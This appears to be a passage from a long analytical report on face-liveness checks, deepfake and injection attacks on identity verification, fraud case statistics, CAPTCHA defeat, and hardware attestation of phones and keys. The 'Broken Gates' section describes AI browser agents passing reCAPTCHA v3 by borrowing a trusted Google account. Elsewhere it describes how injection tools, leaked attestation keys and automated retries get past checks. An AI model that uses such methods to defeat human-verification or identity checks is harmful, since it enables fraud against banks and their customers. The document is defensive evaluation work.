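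NIST did not describe the attack types that few developers could detect. On one of these, the best algorithm missed 13% of attacks and the tenth best missed 59%. With missed attacks limited to 1%, the lowest rejection rate for genuine photos was 20%. Combining the scores of four of the better algorithms beat the best single algorithm in every impersonation category, so buyers can benefit from using several products together.

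These results cover software that judges an ordinary colour picture. NIST did not test active checks, or cameras with depth or infrared sensors, so the figures do not apply to phones that unlock using such sensors.

### Tests by the Department of Homeland Security

In 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested complete products with human users at its Maryland Test Facility. The tests covered six active and fifteen passive systems and involved 660 people and more than 1,200 presentation attacks, according to *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* by the trade news site Biometric Update. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median error rate on screens and printouts was 2%, but one system had an error rate of 88%.

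Acceptance rates for genuine users varied just as much. The active systems accepted between 41% and 94% of them, with a median of 85%. People aged 46 and over had errors 20% of the time, compared with 9% for younger adults, so a bank with older customers should expect a higher error rate for genuine users (BPCER) than the headline figure. The median passive system made no errors with genuine users, though the worst accepted only 62% of them.

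To open an account, a service usually has to validate an identity document and match the user's face to it, as well as check liveness, and each step loses some genuine users. If three steps each accept 95%, only 86% of users get through. DHS looked at more than 3,000 combinations of systems, and Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports that 5% of them verified at least 90% of legitimate users.

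Lighting and phones explain part of the spread. The DHS-sponsored *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive systems on images of 634 volunteers, taken with three phone models. The vendors had set their systems to target a BPCER of 1%. In office light, with staff guiding the user, seven of the nine stayed below 3% on every phone. When an app took the picture without staff help, four stayed below 3%. In dim light, only one did. One system rejected no genuine users in office light, but in dim light it rejected 66% of them on an iPhone and 4% on a Samsung.

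Howard and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate these effects. It predicts that a system with a BPCER of 1.4% in office light will have 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in dim light. The study included no attacks, but its results matter for security because operators set thresholds to suit their genuine users. Loosening a threshold so that a system works in dim light also makes the system easier to fool in daylight.

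DHS repeated the exercise in 2025 as the Remote Identity Validation Rally, with new entrants and attacks. It assessed six active and twelve passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one passive system met the threshold for attacks accepted (APCER), although eight met the threshold for genuine users rejected (BPCER). Three active systems met the APCER threshold, but only one, from Idemia Public Security, met every threshold. It accepted 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of genuine users, just inside the 5% limit.

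The successful passive system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. At those rates, it would reject 98 attackers and at most 50 customers in the bank's 10,000 sessions. About two-thirds or more of the rejections would therefore be attacks, compared with 8% for the Brno prototype. But the two tests used different attacks, and Paravision's figures don't cover live face swaps that bypass the camera.

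*Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), a vendor announcement, reports that the company's product was the only one of the eighteen to accept no attacks, including Class C attacks, which take special hardware and considerable resources. It also reports that several competitors failed against Class A, the simplest attacks. Identy.io's BPCER was 3.4% on Android and about 6% on Apple phones. The announcement does not give the number of attacks, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on the true acceptance rate.

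A more expensive attack is not always harder to detect. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that a passive system from Aware, another vendor, stopped every Class C attack but failed to meet the overall APCER threshold, so it must have let through too many of the cheaper fakes.

### Why these tests miss injected video

Checks that stop masks and screens look for traces of them in the camera image, such as the edge of a mask or the pattern of a display. Injected video may contain none of these traces. An injected recording of the real customer shows a real face with natural skin and movement, so only a fresh challenge or control over the path from the camera can expose it.

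A product could therefore stop every mask in the Maryland tests and still accept every injected recording. Ngan and colleagues excluded injection from the NIST evaluation, and noted that software on a personal device can be hard to tell from a physical camera. The international standard for testing presentation attacks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, does not cover injection either, as Firc and colleagues noted when they used its two error rates for their injected sessions.

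The European standards body CEN has a separate specification for these attacks, CEN/TS 18099, which distinguishes the fake content from the method that carries it into the system. The identity-checking company Persona (2026) describes three levels in a guide. For Level 1, a vendor only has to state that its product meets the minimum technical requirements. Level 2 requires a test with at least ten kinds of fake content and two methods, and Level 3 requires fifteen kinds and three methods. Testers also count rejected genuine users, so a product can't pass by rejecting everybody.

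According to CEN's summary, the specification *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) does not cover the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the chips that hold keys. An attested device's strongest defence against injection may be a chip that authenticates the path from camera to app, and a Level 3 result gives a buyer no assurance about that chip.

An international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is still a working draft, and ISO plans to publish it in 2027. It builds on the European specification and will probably weight attacks by their complexity, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. The test laboratory iBeta has begun testing products up to Level 3 of the European specification, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*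 (2026).

The US digital identity guidelines, NIST SP 800-63-4, adopt a recommendation from the 2024 DHS tests that services choose systems with error rates below 10%. According to Biometric Update, this figure came from tests of identity documents, which used a thousand real cards and a thousand fakes, so it is not a limit for liveness checks.

### Checking where the video came from

A verifier can try to establish whether the video came from a physical camera instead of judging the face. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method from Verigram, a company in Kazakhstan that sells identity checks. During a browser login, the site requests a new picture size and frame rate from the camera, then records how the camera responds and how quickly. A physical camera usually needs time to adjust its hardware, while software that imitates one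 may respond faster or report a change that it never made. A machine-learning model classifies the session from these responses, without using the picture.

The researchers collected 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, and set aside a fifth of each for the final test. All their models reached an AUC above 0.9, which sounds high, but the error rates at fixed thresholds were poor:

| Attacks accepted (APCER) | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) |
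|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

A bank that wanted to miss only 1% of attacks would turn away two customers in three. The last row is imprecise because the final test contained about 562 attacks, and 0.1% of 562 is about half an attack. It in effect describes a threshold at which no attack got through. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues mention that a larger training set noticeably improved the results, but they give no figures.

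They recommend running the method at a loose threshold as one layer among several. Suppose a service combined it, at 10% APCER, with the Brno system, and rejected anyone who failed either check. If the two made their errors independently, their attack acceptance rates would multiply, so the service would accept only 0.28% of attacks. Their false rejection rates would nearly add, so it would reject 24% of genuine users.

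The method also relies on answers from the user's own device. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could falsify those answers, but think this would probably take more expertise and effort than it was worth. That is less likely to hold once an attacker can have an AI model write and test the code.

Sensor noise is harder to imitate, at least in principle. Every camera sensor has tiny manufacturing flaws that make some pixels slightly more sensitive to light than others, which leaves a faint, constant pattern in its pictures. *Addressing deepfake issue in selfie-banking through camera-based authentication* (Mukherjee and Mohanty, 2025) proposes that a bank extract this pattern from about twenty images when a customer enrols a phone, store it, and compare it with the pattern in each new selfie. A matching score of 50 or more is taken to mean that the selfie came from the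 same camera.

The researchers tried the noise test with a laptop camera, a webcam and a smartphone, and with deepfakes from a single tool. The deepfakes passed a simple blink-and-eye-movement check that the researchers had written, but all of them failed the noise test. With the webcam, a real photo scored 189 and the deepfake 0.4. With the laptop, the real photo scored 102 and the deepfake 45.4, less than five points below the passing limit. A deepfake based on a photo from a different camera scored almost zero, so the laptop deepfake may have kept some noise from the customer's own photo.

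Three cameras are too few to estimate an error rate. Mukherjee and Mohanty mention that low resolution and compression weaken the method and that image generators may learn to copy sensor noise. A match would also leave the analog hole open, because it shows only that the enrolled camera took the picture.

### Attackers who adapt

Unlike a laboratory, which chooses its attacks before the test begins, a fraudster can choose new ones after seeing what fails. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) points out that people who attack online identity checks work in private, at low cost, and can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the Brno system's 2.8%, that is 51% after 25 attempts. The attacker's overall chance is lower if the system limits attempts or if a fake that fails once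 is likely to fail again, and higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

An attacker's choice of fake and target matters as much as persistence. An average APCER gives the success rate for an attacker who uses types of fake in the same proportions as the laboratory. A real attacker can concentrate on the type that works, such as the one that got past NIST's best algorithm 13% of the time. The attacker can also pick the service with the weakest product, which could make a large difference, since the 2024 DHS results had a median of 2% and a worst case of 88%.

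These tests did not include attackers who adapted to the check. NIST ran the algorithms on archived images, and the Brno researchers did not alter their swaps in response to the detector's scores. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues cite studies in which attackers altered deepfakes to evade detectors, in some cases without knowing how the detector worked. Software that can alter a fake, submit it and read the result could repeat this many times without a skilled person watching.

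Defenders adapt too, so a poor result from 2024 may not describe the current product. NIST kept some of its attack types secret so that developers could not tune their algorithms to them, which makes its scores a better guide to unfamiliar attacks than scores on public test sets. But the secret images stay the same while attack tools improve. Firc and colleagues recommend that verifiers test their gestures again whenever attack tools change. To account for persistent attackers as well, a laboratory would have to let them keep trying and report how many attempts and how much money they needed for their first success. None of the published results described here includes these figures.

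## Fraud reports and what they can show

Most published evidence about attacks outside the laboratory comes from companies that sell fraud protection, and the rest comes from police, courts and governments. Few of these sources publish the share of attempts that succeed or the money lost when they do, the two figures that would show how well checks work in practice.

### One lender, 8,065 attempts

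*Weaponized AI* (2026), a white paper from the Singapore-based cybersecurity company Group-IB, gives the most detailed count. It reports that Group-IB helped a lender identify 8,065 attempts between January and August 2025 to pass the lender's online identity check for loans with AI-generated photos. Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* calls them injection attacks on a liveness check, while Group-IB describes them only as deepfake photos.

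Group-IB did not publish how many attempts succeeded. It reports 5,702 fraudulent accounts, but not whether they passed the check or whether the lender paid out any loans on them. If they all passed, 71% of the attempts succeeded. The share could be far lower if the lender creates an account as soon as someone applies.

The dates also conflict. Group-IB writes that 1,618 of the 8,065 attempts took place between September and December 2024, before the stated period began. If the total covers twelve months, the other 6,447 took place between January and August 2025.

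Group-IB added new detection rules at the end of November 2024 and credits them with disrupting the fraud, because the number of new devices fell from 64 in November to 2 in December. Its monthly figures add up to 130 new devices from September to December and 88 from January to August. Between those periods, though, attempts rose from about 400 a month to about 800, and attempts per new device rose from 12 to 73. The rules may have pushed fraudsters to reuse their equipment, or they may have revealed attempts that the lender had previously missed.

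An earlier Group-IB investigation, at an Indonesian lender in 2024, is clearer about the outcome. The lender's app had protections against tampering and an identity check that combined face recognition with a liveness check. Fraudsters got past both with altered photos from stolen identity documents. Group-IB traced more than 1,100 attempts to 45 devices, although many of those devices were probably copies of the app running on a single phone.

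This account also gives the total number of users, which is rare. Group-IB put the fraud rate at 0.05%, or just over 1,000 cases among two million users. It then applied that rate to 166.2 million working-age Indonesians, assumed a loan of $5,000 per case, and estimated losses of $138.5 million over three months. Those inputs multiply to $415.5 million, exactly three times the estimate. Both figures are extrapolations from one lender, not observed losses.

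A count of detected attempts also leaves out the ones that nobody noticed. If a check catches *D* attacks and misses a share *a* of all attacks, the number missed is

*D* · *a* / (1 − *a*).

The same published count of caught attacks can be consistent with very different numbers of missed ones. If a check had caught 8,065 attacks by itself, about 230 more would have got through at the 2.8% APCER of the Brno prototype, and about 59,000 more at the 88% error rate of the worst product in the 2024 DHS tests.

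### Percentages without counts

Only 5 of the 88 devices in the Group-IB case ran Apple's iOS. iProov, a British company that sells face checks, has since reported that injection attacks on iOS rose by 14% in the first half of 2025 and by 1,151% in the second half, each compared with the same half of 2024 (*Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks*, 2026). The increase for the whole year was 741%.

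The press release gives percentages but no absolute numbers, so attacks could have risen from 100 to about 840 or from 100,000 to about 840,000. The starting point was probably low, since Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attack surge spreads to iOS* describes iPhones as having been relatively immune for years. iProov relies on its own monitoring, so more customers or closer attention could also have raised the count.

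The increase also does not show that anyone has broken the iPhone's secure hardware. Biometric Update's *iProov warns of new deepfake injection tool for iOS* describes an attack tool that ran on jailbroken phones. Its makers aimed it at services with weak face checks or none.

*The Professionalization of Fraud*, a report by Entrust, which sells identity checks, covers September 2025 to August 2026. It reports 224% more injection attacks than a year earlier, but only a 40% rise in the rate of such attacks. If the rate means attacks per session checked, Entrust checked about 3.24 / 1.40 = 2.3 times as many sessions as before, which would account for most of the increase in attacks.

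Sources also use different denominators. *Finance companies fight back against AI deepfakes* (Lim, 2025) reports a figure from the payments company Ant International that more than 70% of new enrolment attempts at some firms were fake. Group-IB's 0.05% is a share of all of a lender's users. The difference matters to a bank deciding how to treat the people it rejects. Attackers would account for 95% of the Brno prototype's rejections if 70% of sessions were attacks, but 0.4% if 0.05% of sessions were.

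### A survey of tools and a staged attack

*Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), a paper by the World Economic Forum's Cybercrime Atlas group, examines 17 face-swap tools and 8 camera-injection tools collected between July 2024 and April 2025. The researchers did not test the face-swap tools, and relied on the makers' statements in public documentation and on websites. According to those statements, five of the tools could swap faces in real time, and three of those five could also feed the result into a video check.

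The researchers examined the eight injection tools more directly, but only at a high level, and did not try them against every commercial product. Most could not synchronize with random prompts. Some got past checks that ran in a web browser, but they generally failed against apps that test their own integrity.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that even moderate-quality face swaps, combined with injection, can deceive some biometric systems, but their survey of documentation cannot establish this. Their finding that most injection tools struggled is also becoming outdated, because they stopped collecting tools in April 2025 and expected rapid improvement.

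A staged attack provides more direct evidence. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that iProov's red team, employees who attack systems to test them, fed face-swapped video into a phone-based check and passed as someone else. (KYC, or "know your customer", is the identity check that financial firms run on new clients.) MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, added the case in December 2025 to ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

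According to Fintech News Singapore, the team beat an active liveness check, which agrees with the earlier laboratory finding that live face swaps can follow instructions. The result shows that the attack can work, but not how often. iProov (2025) describes the catalogue as based on real-world attacks, but this case took place in a test environment and had no victim.

### Cases that reached the police

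Court and police cases involve real victims. In March 2026, prosecutors told an Amsterdam court that a man had used doctored pictures of his own face to open 46 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names (*Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, DutchNews.nl, 2026). He had collected some of the identity documents by advertising a flat for rent. In June he was sentenced to two and a half years in prison (van Dijke, *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan*, RTL Z, 2026).

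According to DutchNews.nl, the bank's check compared a selfie with the photo on the identity document. The case therefore shows that face matching failed, but not necessarily that a liveness check did. Prosecutors asked for €6,240 in compensation for the bank, or about €136 per account. That sum may not include money that other people lost through the accounts.

In a Spanish case involving live video, police arrested a man whom they accuse of 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026). His target was a company that issues digital certificates, which people use to sign documents with legal effect. A single success would have given him a genuine certificate in someone else's name, and signatures made with it would have passed every later cryptographic check. SC Media does not report how many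 attempts succeeded. OECD's *AI Deepfake Used for Identity Fraud Uncovered After System Malfunction in Murcia* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the case as realised harm, but its summary is AI-generated.

Both men gave themselves away. The Dutch fraudster submitted a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man, and the Spanish suspect's software briefly failed and showed his real face. Fraudsters who avoid such mistakes may never appear in court records, so these cases cannot show how common the crime is or how good the best fakes are.

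The largest sum linked to a defeated face check comes from Vietnam, where banks must scan the sender's face for any transfer of 10 million dong (about $400) or more. Biometric Update reports that a ring there laundered about $39 million, supposedly from a gambling website. The ring hired local people to open bank accounts and each supply a 30-second video of their face. It then used AI versions of these faces to pass the scans and move money through the accounts without the owners' knowledge. Police froze a thousand accounts.

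The $39 million is the amount laundered, not the banks' losses. The ring had already paid real people to open the accounts, and with AI it did not need them again for each transfer.

*AI Deepfakes Threaten Financial Systems* (IANS, 2026) reports a more general warning from India's Home Ministry that criminals collect people's faces through deceptive video calls and that the resulting deepfakes can pass liveness and video identity checks. The warning shows what officials consider possible, but it does not measure how often this happens.

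### The Hong Kong video call

The best-known deepfake fraud relied on a video meeting and involved no liveness check. In early 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong received a message asking for a secret transaction and suspected a scam. A video meeting with people who looked like familiar colleagues removed the doubt, and the worker transferred about $25 million. In a white paper, Group-IB says every other participant in the meeting was fake. Elsewhere in the paper, it identifies the victim as the company's finance chief, deceived by a fake chief executive.

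Oz Forensics (2026), another company that sells face checks, says Hong Kong police found that the fraudsters used pre-recorded video. An unexpected request, such as asking a colleague to turn their head, might therefore have exposed them. But a presence check on the worker making the payment would have passed, because the worker was a real person and approved the transfer. Binding the approval to the exact payment would not have helped either, since the worker intended to send that amount. A signature from the real finance chief's own key would have been more useful, because the fraudsters had only the chief's likeness.

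The case nevertheless appears in advertising for identity checks. iProov's *2026 Threat Intelligence* (2026), a web page promoting the company's report, displays the $25 million beside the 1,151% rise in attacks on iPhones. The $25 million concerns a deceived employee and the rise concerns attempts on automated checks, so neither figure is evidence for the other.

*Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) reports that fraudsters took €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram through AI impersonation. Entrust found that reports of social engineering, in which a fraudster manipulates a genuine user or employee, rose by 520% in a year. Their share of all its fraud reports rose from 0.34% to 4.06% over two years. Entrust attributes this to better checks pushing attackers towards people. That is plausible, but customers may also have become better at recognising and reporting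 this kind of fraud.

### How far the field and the laboratory agree

The two kinds of evidence agree most clearly on injection. Entrust reports that a significant share of injected material consists of genuine photos and videos of real people, which tests with masks and screens do not cover. The findings on timing also agree. The Brno volunteers took longer to complete gestures when using face-swap tools, and the Cybercrime Atlas researchers found that most injection tools responded too slowly to random prompts.

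Error rates are much harder to compare. A laboratory can calculate an APCER because it knows how many attacks it made, whereas a vendor knows only the attacks it found. Vendors' attack counts also leave out genuine customers whom the checks rejected, so no one can calculate a BPCER from them.

Liang (2026), in *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox*, reports that Ping An achieved over 96% accuracy in a trial run by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's banking regulator. Accuracy combines missed attacks and genuine customers wrongly rejected into one figure. If one session in a hundred were an attack, a check that accepted everybody would be 99% accurate.

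Four of the eight injection tools in the Cybercrime Atlas survey needed a device whose built-in protections had been removed, as did the iPhone tool that iProov found. Hardware attestation of the device's condition could expose such a phone before any software analyses the face, but only if the phone's secure hardware reports that condition accurately.

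## Security research on attested phones and keys

Besides backing up face checks, hardware attestation is starting to replace puzzles on websites, because paid services and AI agents now get past the checks that most sites rely on. Its value depends on the chips, the companies that certify them and the software that reads the chips' attestations, and researchers have found failures in all three.

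### Puzzles and borrowed trust

*Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested four common defences against seven commercial puzzle-solving services and eight AI browser agents, which are programs that operate a web browser for a user. hCaptcha and Google's reCAPTCHA v2 can show the visitor a puzzle, while Cloudflare's Turnstile and Google's reCAPTCHA v3 judge the visit mainly from background signals. reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a score from 0 to 1, and by default a site accepts scores above 0.5.

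The researchers built their own login pages and gave each service 100 attempts at every defence it supported. All seven services passed reCAPTCHA v2 every time. Only two offered to solve hCaptcha. Both always passed its easy setting, and on the hard setting one passed every time and the other passed 58% of the time. The services did far worse against reCAPTCHA v3. Three never reached the threshold, the best reached it 63% of the time, and the average was 23%.

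A solved CAPTCHA puzzle can be bought from one party and submitted by another. reCAPTCHA v3 scores the whole visit instead, and a remote solving service cannot easily supply the history behind that visit. A browser agent can supply it because it conducts the visit itself.

Ousat and colleagues first tested six of the agents as their makers supply them, 20 times per defence. One declined to submit login forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. The only one that consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3 worked inside a real user's browser that was signed in to a Google account. The researchers then tested four agents, changing only the browser. reCAPTCHA v3 rejected every attempt until the browser came with an established Google account, and then admitted each agent in at least 18 of 20 attempts. Twenty straight rejections are compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 14%,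 but the jump from none to nearly all is too large to be chance. Turnstile's decisions depended on the browser software and how the agent operated it, but not on the account's history.

The agent's intelligence hardly mattered. In a further test, two agent programs attempted 800 logins using four different language models. They completed 710, all with reCAPTCHA v3 scores of 0.9 or higher. The other 90 failed because the agent did not finish the login. GPT-4o-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024, completed 99 of 100 attempts in one of the programs. A site cannot shut such agents out by raising its score threshold, because they already score as high as genuine users.

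If a trusted account costs *A* to obtain and an attacker uses it *n* times, it therefore adds *A*/*n* to the cost of each attempt, and *A*/*n* approaches zero as *n* grows. The saving lasts only while Google trusts the account. The tests also used only desktop Chrome and the researchers' own sites, and Google can change its scoring at any time. But reCAPTCHA v3 is the most common of the four defences, appearing on 67% of the 35,786 popular sites where Ousat and colleagues found any of them.

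They recommend tying trust to something an attacker cannot move from one browser to another, such as an attested device. They leave the question of how much this would raise an attacker's costs to future work.

### Google's phone check

Cloudflare had already tried attested hardware as a replacement for puzzles. In *Let The Right One In*, Whalen, Meunier and colleagues (2022) analysed 1,896 sessions in which visitors tried Cloudflare's check on their own devices. The check took 10.6 seconds, about half as long as a picture puzzle, and 75% of the 93 people who answered a survey said they were likely to use it. But only about half of the attempts succeeded, so a site that adopted the check would have needed another way to let everyone else in.

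Google announced its own hardware check on 22 April 2026 as part of Fraud Defense, a product that absorbs reCAPTCHA. According to *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026), a site can use the check to ask for a human when an agent's behaviour looks fraudulent. heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles* gives the example of a shop that shows a QR code during a risky order.

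The customer scans the code with a phone. According to Google Cloud, the phone then performs the verification in its trusted execution environment, a protected part of the main processor. On Android, the customer presses one button to confirm and another to finish. On an iPhone, the customer presses only the button to finish. If the customer is already browsing on a phone, a button replaces the code.

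CyberInsider, a privacy news site, reports that Google has not publicly presented the feature as hardware attestation, although the site quotes critics who describe it that way. The closest published account of what an Android phone can prove to a service is Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*. The API tells a service whether a request comes from the genuine app on a genuine, certified Android device. *I-HITL* (2026), a design for keeping people in control of AI agents, adds that the API's verdict covers whether the phone has an unmodified system, recent security patches and a locked bootloader, the program that starts the operating system.

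A pass is therefore evidence that an approved phone responded. It is weak evidence of user presence, because the documented steps include a button press but no fingerprint or face scan. The steps also do not establish that the person with the phone is the one using the browser, or that this person agreed to what the browser is doing. Google Cloud's page describes no limit on how many visitors can pass using one phone, so passes are not a reliable count of people.

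The check is also optional for now. Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* list it on 24 July 2026 as a Preview, meaning it is not fully released, and entries up to 25 August show no change. Google describes it as experimental on its help page and offers picture and audio puzzles to anyone who cannot complete it.

Those alternatives limit the phone check's protection, because an attacker can choose whichever check is cheaper to pass. The services in *Broken Gates* charged at most half a cent per puzzle, so the phone check adds little protection against an attacker who chooses puzzles. It would add more if Google removed the puzzles, but people without a suitable phone would then be locked out.

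Google is also testing a check that needs no phone. *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA* (McNeal, 2026) describes a webcam test that analyses video of the user waving or making other hand gestures. Testers passed it with a stock photo, according to *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan* (James, 2026). Both reports cover an early version and give no success rate, but the result shows why Google might want evidence from a phone's secure hardware as well as from a camera.

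### Google's case and its critics

Google's case for the phone check is based on cost. Google Cloud argues that automation and click farms, where workers solve puzzles in bulk, can defeat visual and audio challenges, and that moving the check to a separate phone makes large attacks harder. Zhen writes that the check should make automated fraud "economically unviable", but the announcement gives no estimate of what an attacker would pay per pass. Google reports that Fraud Defense reduced account takeovers by an average of 51%, but it attributes this to combining signals from a customer's whole visit, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the phone check.

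Neither argument covers device farms, whose phones pass attestation because they are genuine. Arkose Labs, which sells a rival form of fraud detection, makes the same point about integrity checks in general.

Critics mainly object that the check excludes some people. On Android, it requires a recent version of Google Play Services, the background software that connects apps to Google. Some independent versions of Android, such as GrapheneOS and CalyxOS, leave out Google's services to protect users' privacy. According to CyberInsider, the cloud storage company MEGA warned that people without a certified phone cannot complete the QR check and that Google may eventually remove the puzzles.

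GrapheneOS's developers add that Play Integrity rejects their security-focused system but accepts older certified phones that may no longer receive security patches. This conflicts with *I-HITL*, which describes recent patches as part of the verdict. Play Integrity has several verdict levels, so the two descriptions may refer to different ones. Either way, a certified phone runs software Google has approved, and some approved phones are less secure than some that Google rejects.

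Doctorow (2026), who writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *Google's new remote attestation scheme* that owners lose control over what their devices disclose. He explains that the protected part of the device prepares the attestation and the owner cannot change it, so a site could refuse anyone whose device it does not approve. Doctorow compares the phone check with Web Environment Integrity, a 2023 Google proposal that would have made computers disclose their software to websites. Google dropped that proposal after public protest. Kushnir (2026) makes the same comparison in *Google Cloud Fraud Defence is just WEI repackaged*, published on the website of a competing puzzle vendor.

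The comparison is only partly fair. The 2023 proposal could have let a site turn away visitors for blocking advertisements in the browser. The phone check examines a phone, so a visitor on a laptop can still use any browser there. But the scan links the laptop visit to a phone, which a picture puzzle does not do, and this creates a new opportunity for tracking. InfoQ's *Google Introduces Cloud Fraud Defense as Successor to reCAPTCHA* reports that earlier in 2026 Google made sites that use reCAPTCHA responsible for deciding how to use visitors' personal data. That change does not limit what the phone sends.

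### How a verifier reads an attestation chain

When an Android app asks for an attested key, the phone returns a chain of certificates. One of them describes the key, including whether it is in the trusted execution environment or in a separate security chip. The certificate can also name the app that created the key and specify that the owner must unlock the key before each use. The phone's attestation key signs this description, and the chain leads back to a Google root certificate.

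Call the root certificate *C*₀ and the last one *C*ₙ, and let *pk*ᵢ be the public key in certificate *C*ᵢ and σᵢ the signature on it. The verifier accepts the chain only if

- *pk*₀ is in its list of trusted roots,
- Verify(*pk*ᵢ₋₁, *C*ᵢ, σᵢ) = 1 for every *i* from 1 to *n*,
- no *C*ᵢ is on the list of revoked certificates, and
- the description contains the challenge that the verifier sent.

According to Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, the verifier must do the checking on its own server, because a compromised phone could falsify the result. It must also read the description nearest the root and ignore any later one, because an attacker can add certificates to the end of a genuine chain. Phones that launched before Android 7 produce certificates in the same format but sign them with a key published in Android's source code, which the verifier can detect only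 by checking the root.

Manufacturers give many security keys the same attestation key so that sites can't recognise an individual device by its certificate. Whalen and colleagues cite a rule from FIDO, the industry alliance for security keys, that at least 100,000 devices must share an attestation key.

The chain covers the chip's key but not the phone's display. *I-HITL* notes that Android's secure hardware can confirm that a fingerprint or face matched, but not what the screen showed at that moment. Linking the person's approval to the payment they saw therefore depends on an intact app and operating system, so the design requires a fresh Play Integrity verdict with every approval.

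Few Android apps have used attestation. *KeyDroid* (2025) found 2,724 requests for attestation in a large sample of Android apps, covering 0.98% of the keys it counted. It also cites a January 2021 scan that found only five of 112,886 apps using attestation. So the security record of Android attestation comes from a period when little depended on it. If popular sites began to require it, a copied key would be worth much more to attackers.

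### Leaked Android keys

Attackers have obtained genuine Android attestation keys without breaking into a chip. *Leaked Keyboxes*, by A-SIT Plus, which develops software for checking attestations, explains that some manufacturers failed to protect the keys they install in phones. Factories should have encrypted each phone's key material so that only that phone could use it, but some shipped it in readable form, a method meant for testing. Anyone who copies such a key can produce attestations that look valid, and people trade the copies.

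Google revokes leaked keys by publishing a list of their certificates, and verifiers that check the list reject them. Google (2019) said it built this system because the existing method of publishing revocations was not flexible enough. It now aims to revoke a leaked key within several days of discovery, though it may take longer when many phones would be affected or when those phones can receive new keys securely.

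If 100,000 phones share a key and one copy leaks, revoking the key makes up to 100,000 honest owners fail the check. XDA Developers' *Google's Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* notes that these owners could lose access to services such as Google Pay and could not fix the problem without sending the phone to the manufacturer. Until Google revokes the key, everyone who trusts it remains exposed to forged attestations.

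Estimates of how long a copied key stays useful vary. A-SIT Plus cites reports from phone hobbyists that Google often revokes traded keys within days or a couple of weeks. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026), an advertisement for a monitoring service, claims that Licel detects keys in malicious use an average of two months before they are revoked. These estimates could both be right, because the shorter one starts when a key becomes widely visible and the longer one when Licel first sees it misused. Neither source publishes the data behind its figure.

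A-SIT Plus considers the danger limited. Criminals who spread malware to other people's phones would need a steady supply of keys that Google had not yet revoked, and phishing is cheaper. Copied keys help most when the attacker controls the phone. Fraudsters who open accounts in bulk do control their phones, so A-SIT Plus's argument is weakest for checks on who can open an account.

Google's longer-term fix is remote key provisioning. The factory records only a public key for each phone, and the private key never leaves the secure hardware. Google later sends the phone short-lived certificates over the internet. The factory therefore has no copy of a private key to leak, and Google can revoke a single phone instead of a whole batch.

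Google introduced remote provisioning in Android 12, and XDA Developers expected it to become mandatory in Android 13. But Google's documentation describes support as optional under its Android 15 policy, and only phones that launch with Android 16 rely on it exclusively.

A verifier can also avoid depending on Google's root after the first visit. GrapheneOS recommends pinning, in which an app remembers one phone's key and requires fresh attestations from it. A key leaked from another phone is then useless to an attacker. Pinning suits a bank that recognises a customer's phone, but it cannot help when a stranger first enrols.

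Even with correct keys, attestation can fail if the verifier's software misreads the certificate chain. *Breaking Chains* (Black Hat USA, 2025), the abstract of a conference talk, reports several flaws in how one service handled Android attestations and a systemic problem in an open-source Google library for reading certificate chains. The work began with a system for stopping bots. Unlike a leaked key, a flaw in a verifier can let in attackers who hold no genuine key, but the verifier's operator can fix it with a software update, without changing any phones.

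### A flaw in certified chips

Secure chips go through some of the strictest security evaluations in the industry, but these evaluations can miss flaws. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab found that a cryptographic library from the chipmaker Infineon leaked information about secret keys through the electromagnetic signals that chips running it give off as they sign. NinjaLab demonstrated the attack, called EUCLEAK, on a YubiKey, one of the most common security keys. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level.

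An attacker needs a few minutes of physical access to the key, expensive equipment and specialist skill. The risk is small for someone worried about a stranger logging in to their email, and NinjaLab advises people to keep using their keys. Stolen passwords are a far more common problem, and a flawed key still protects against them.

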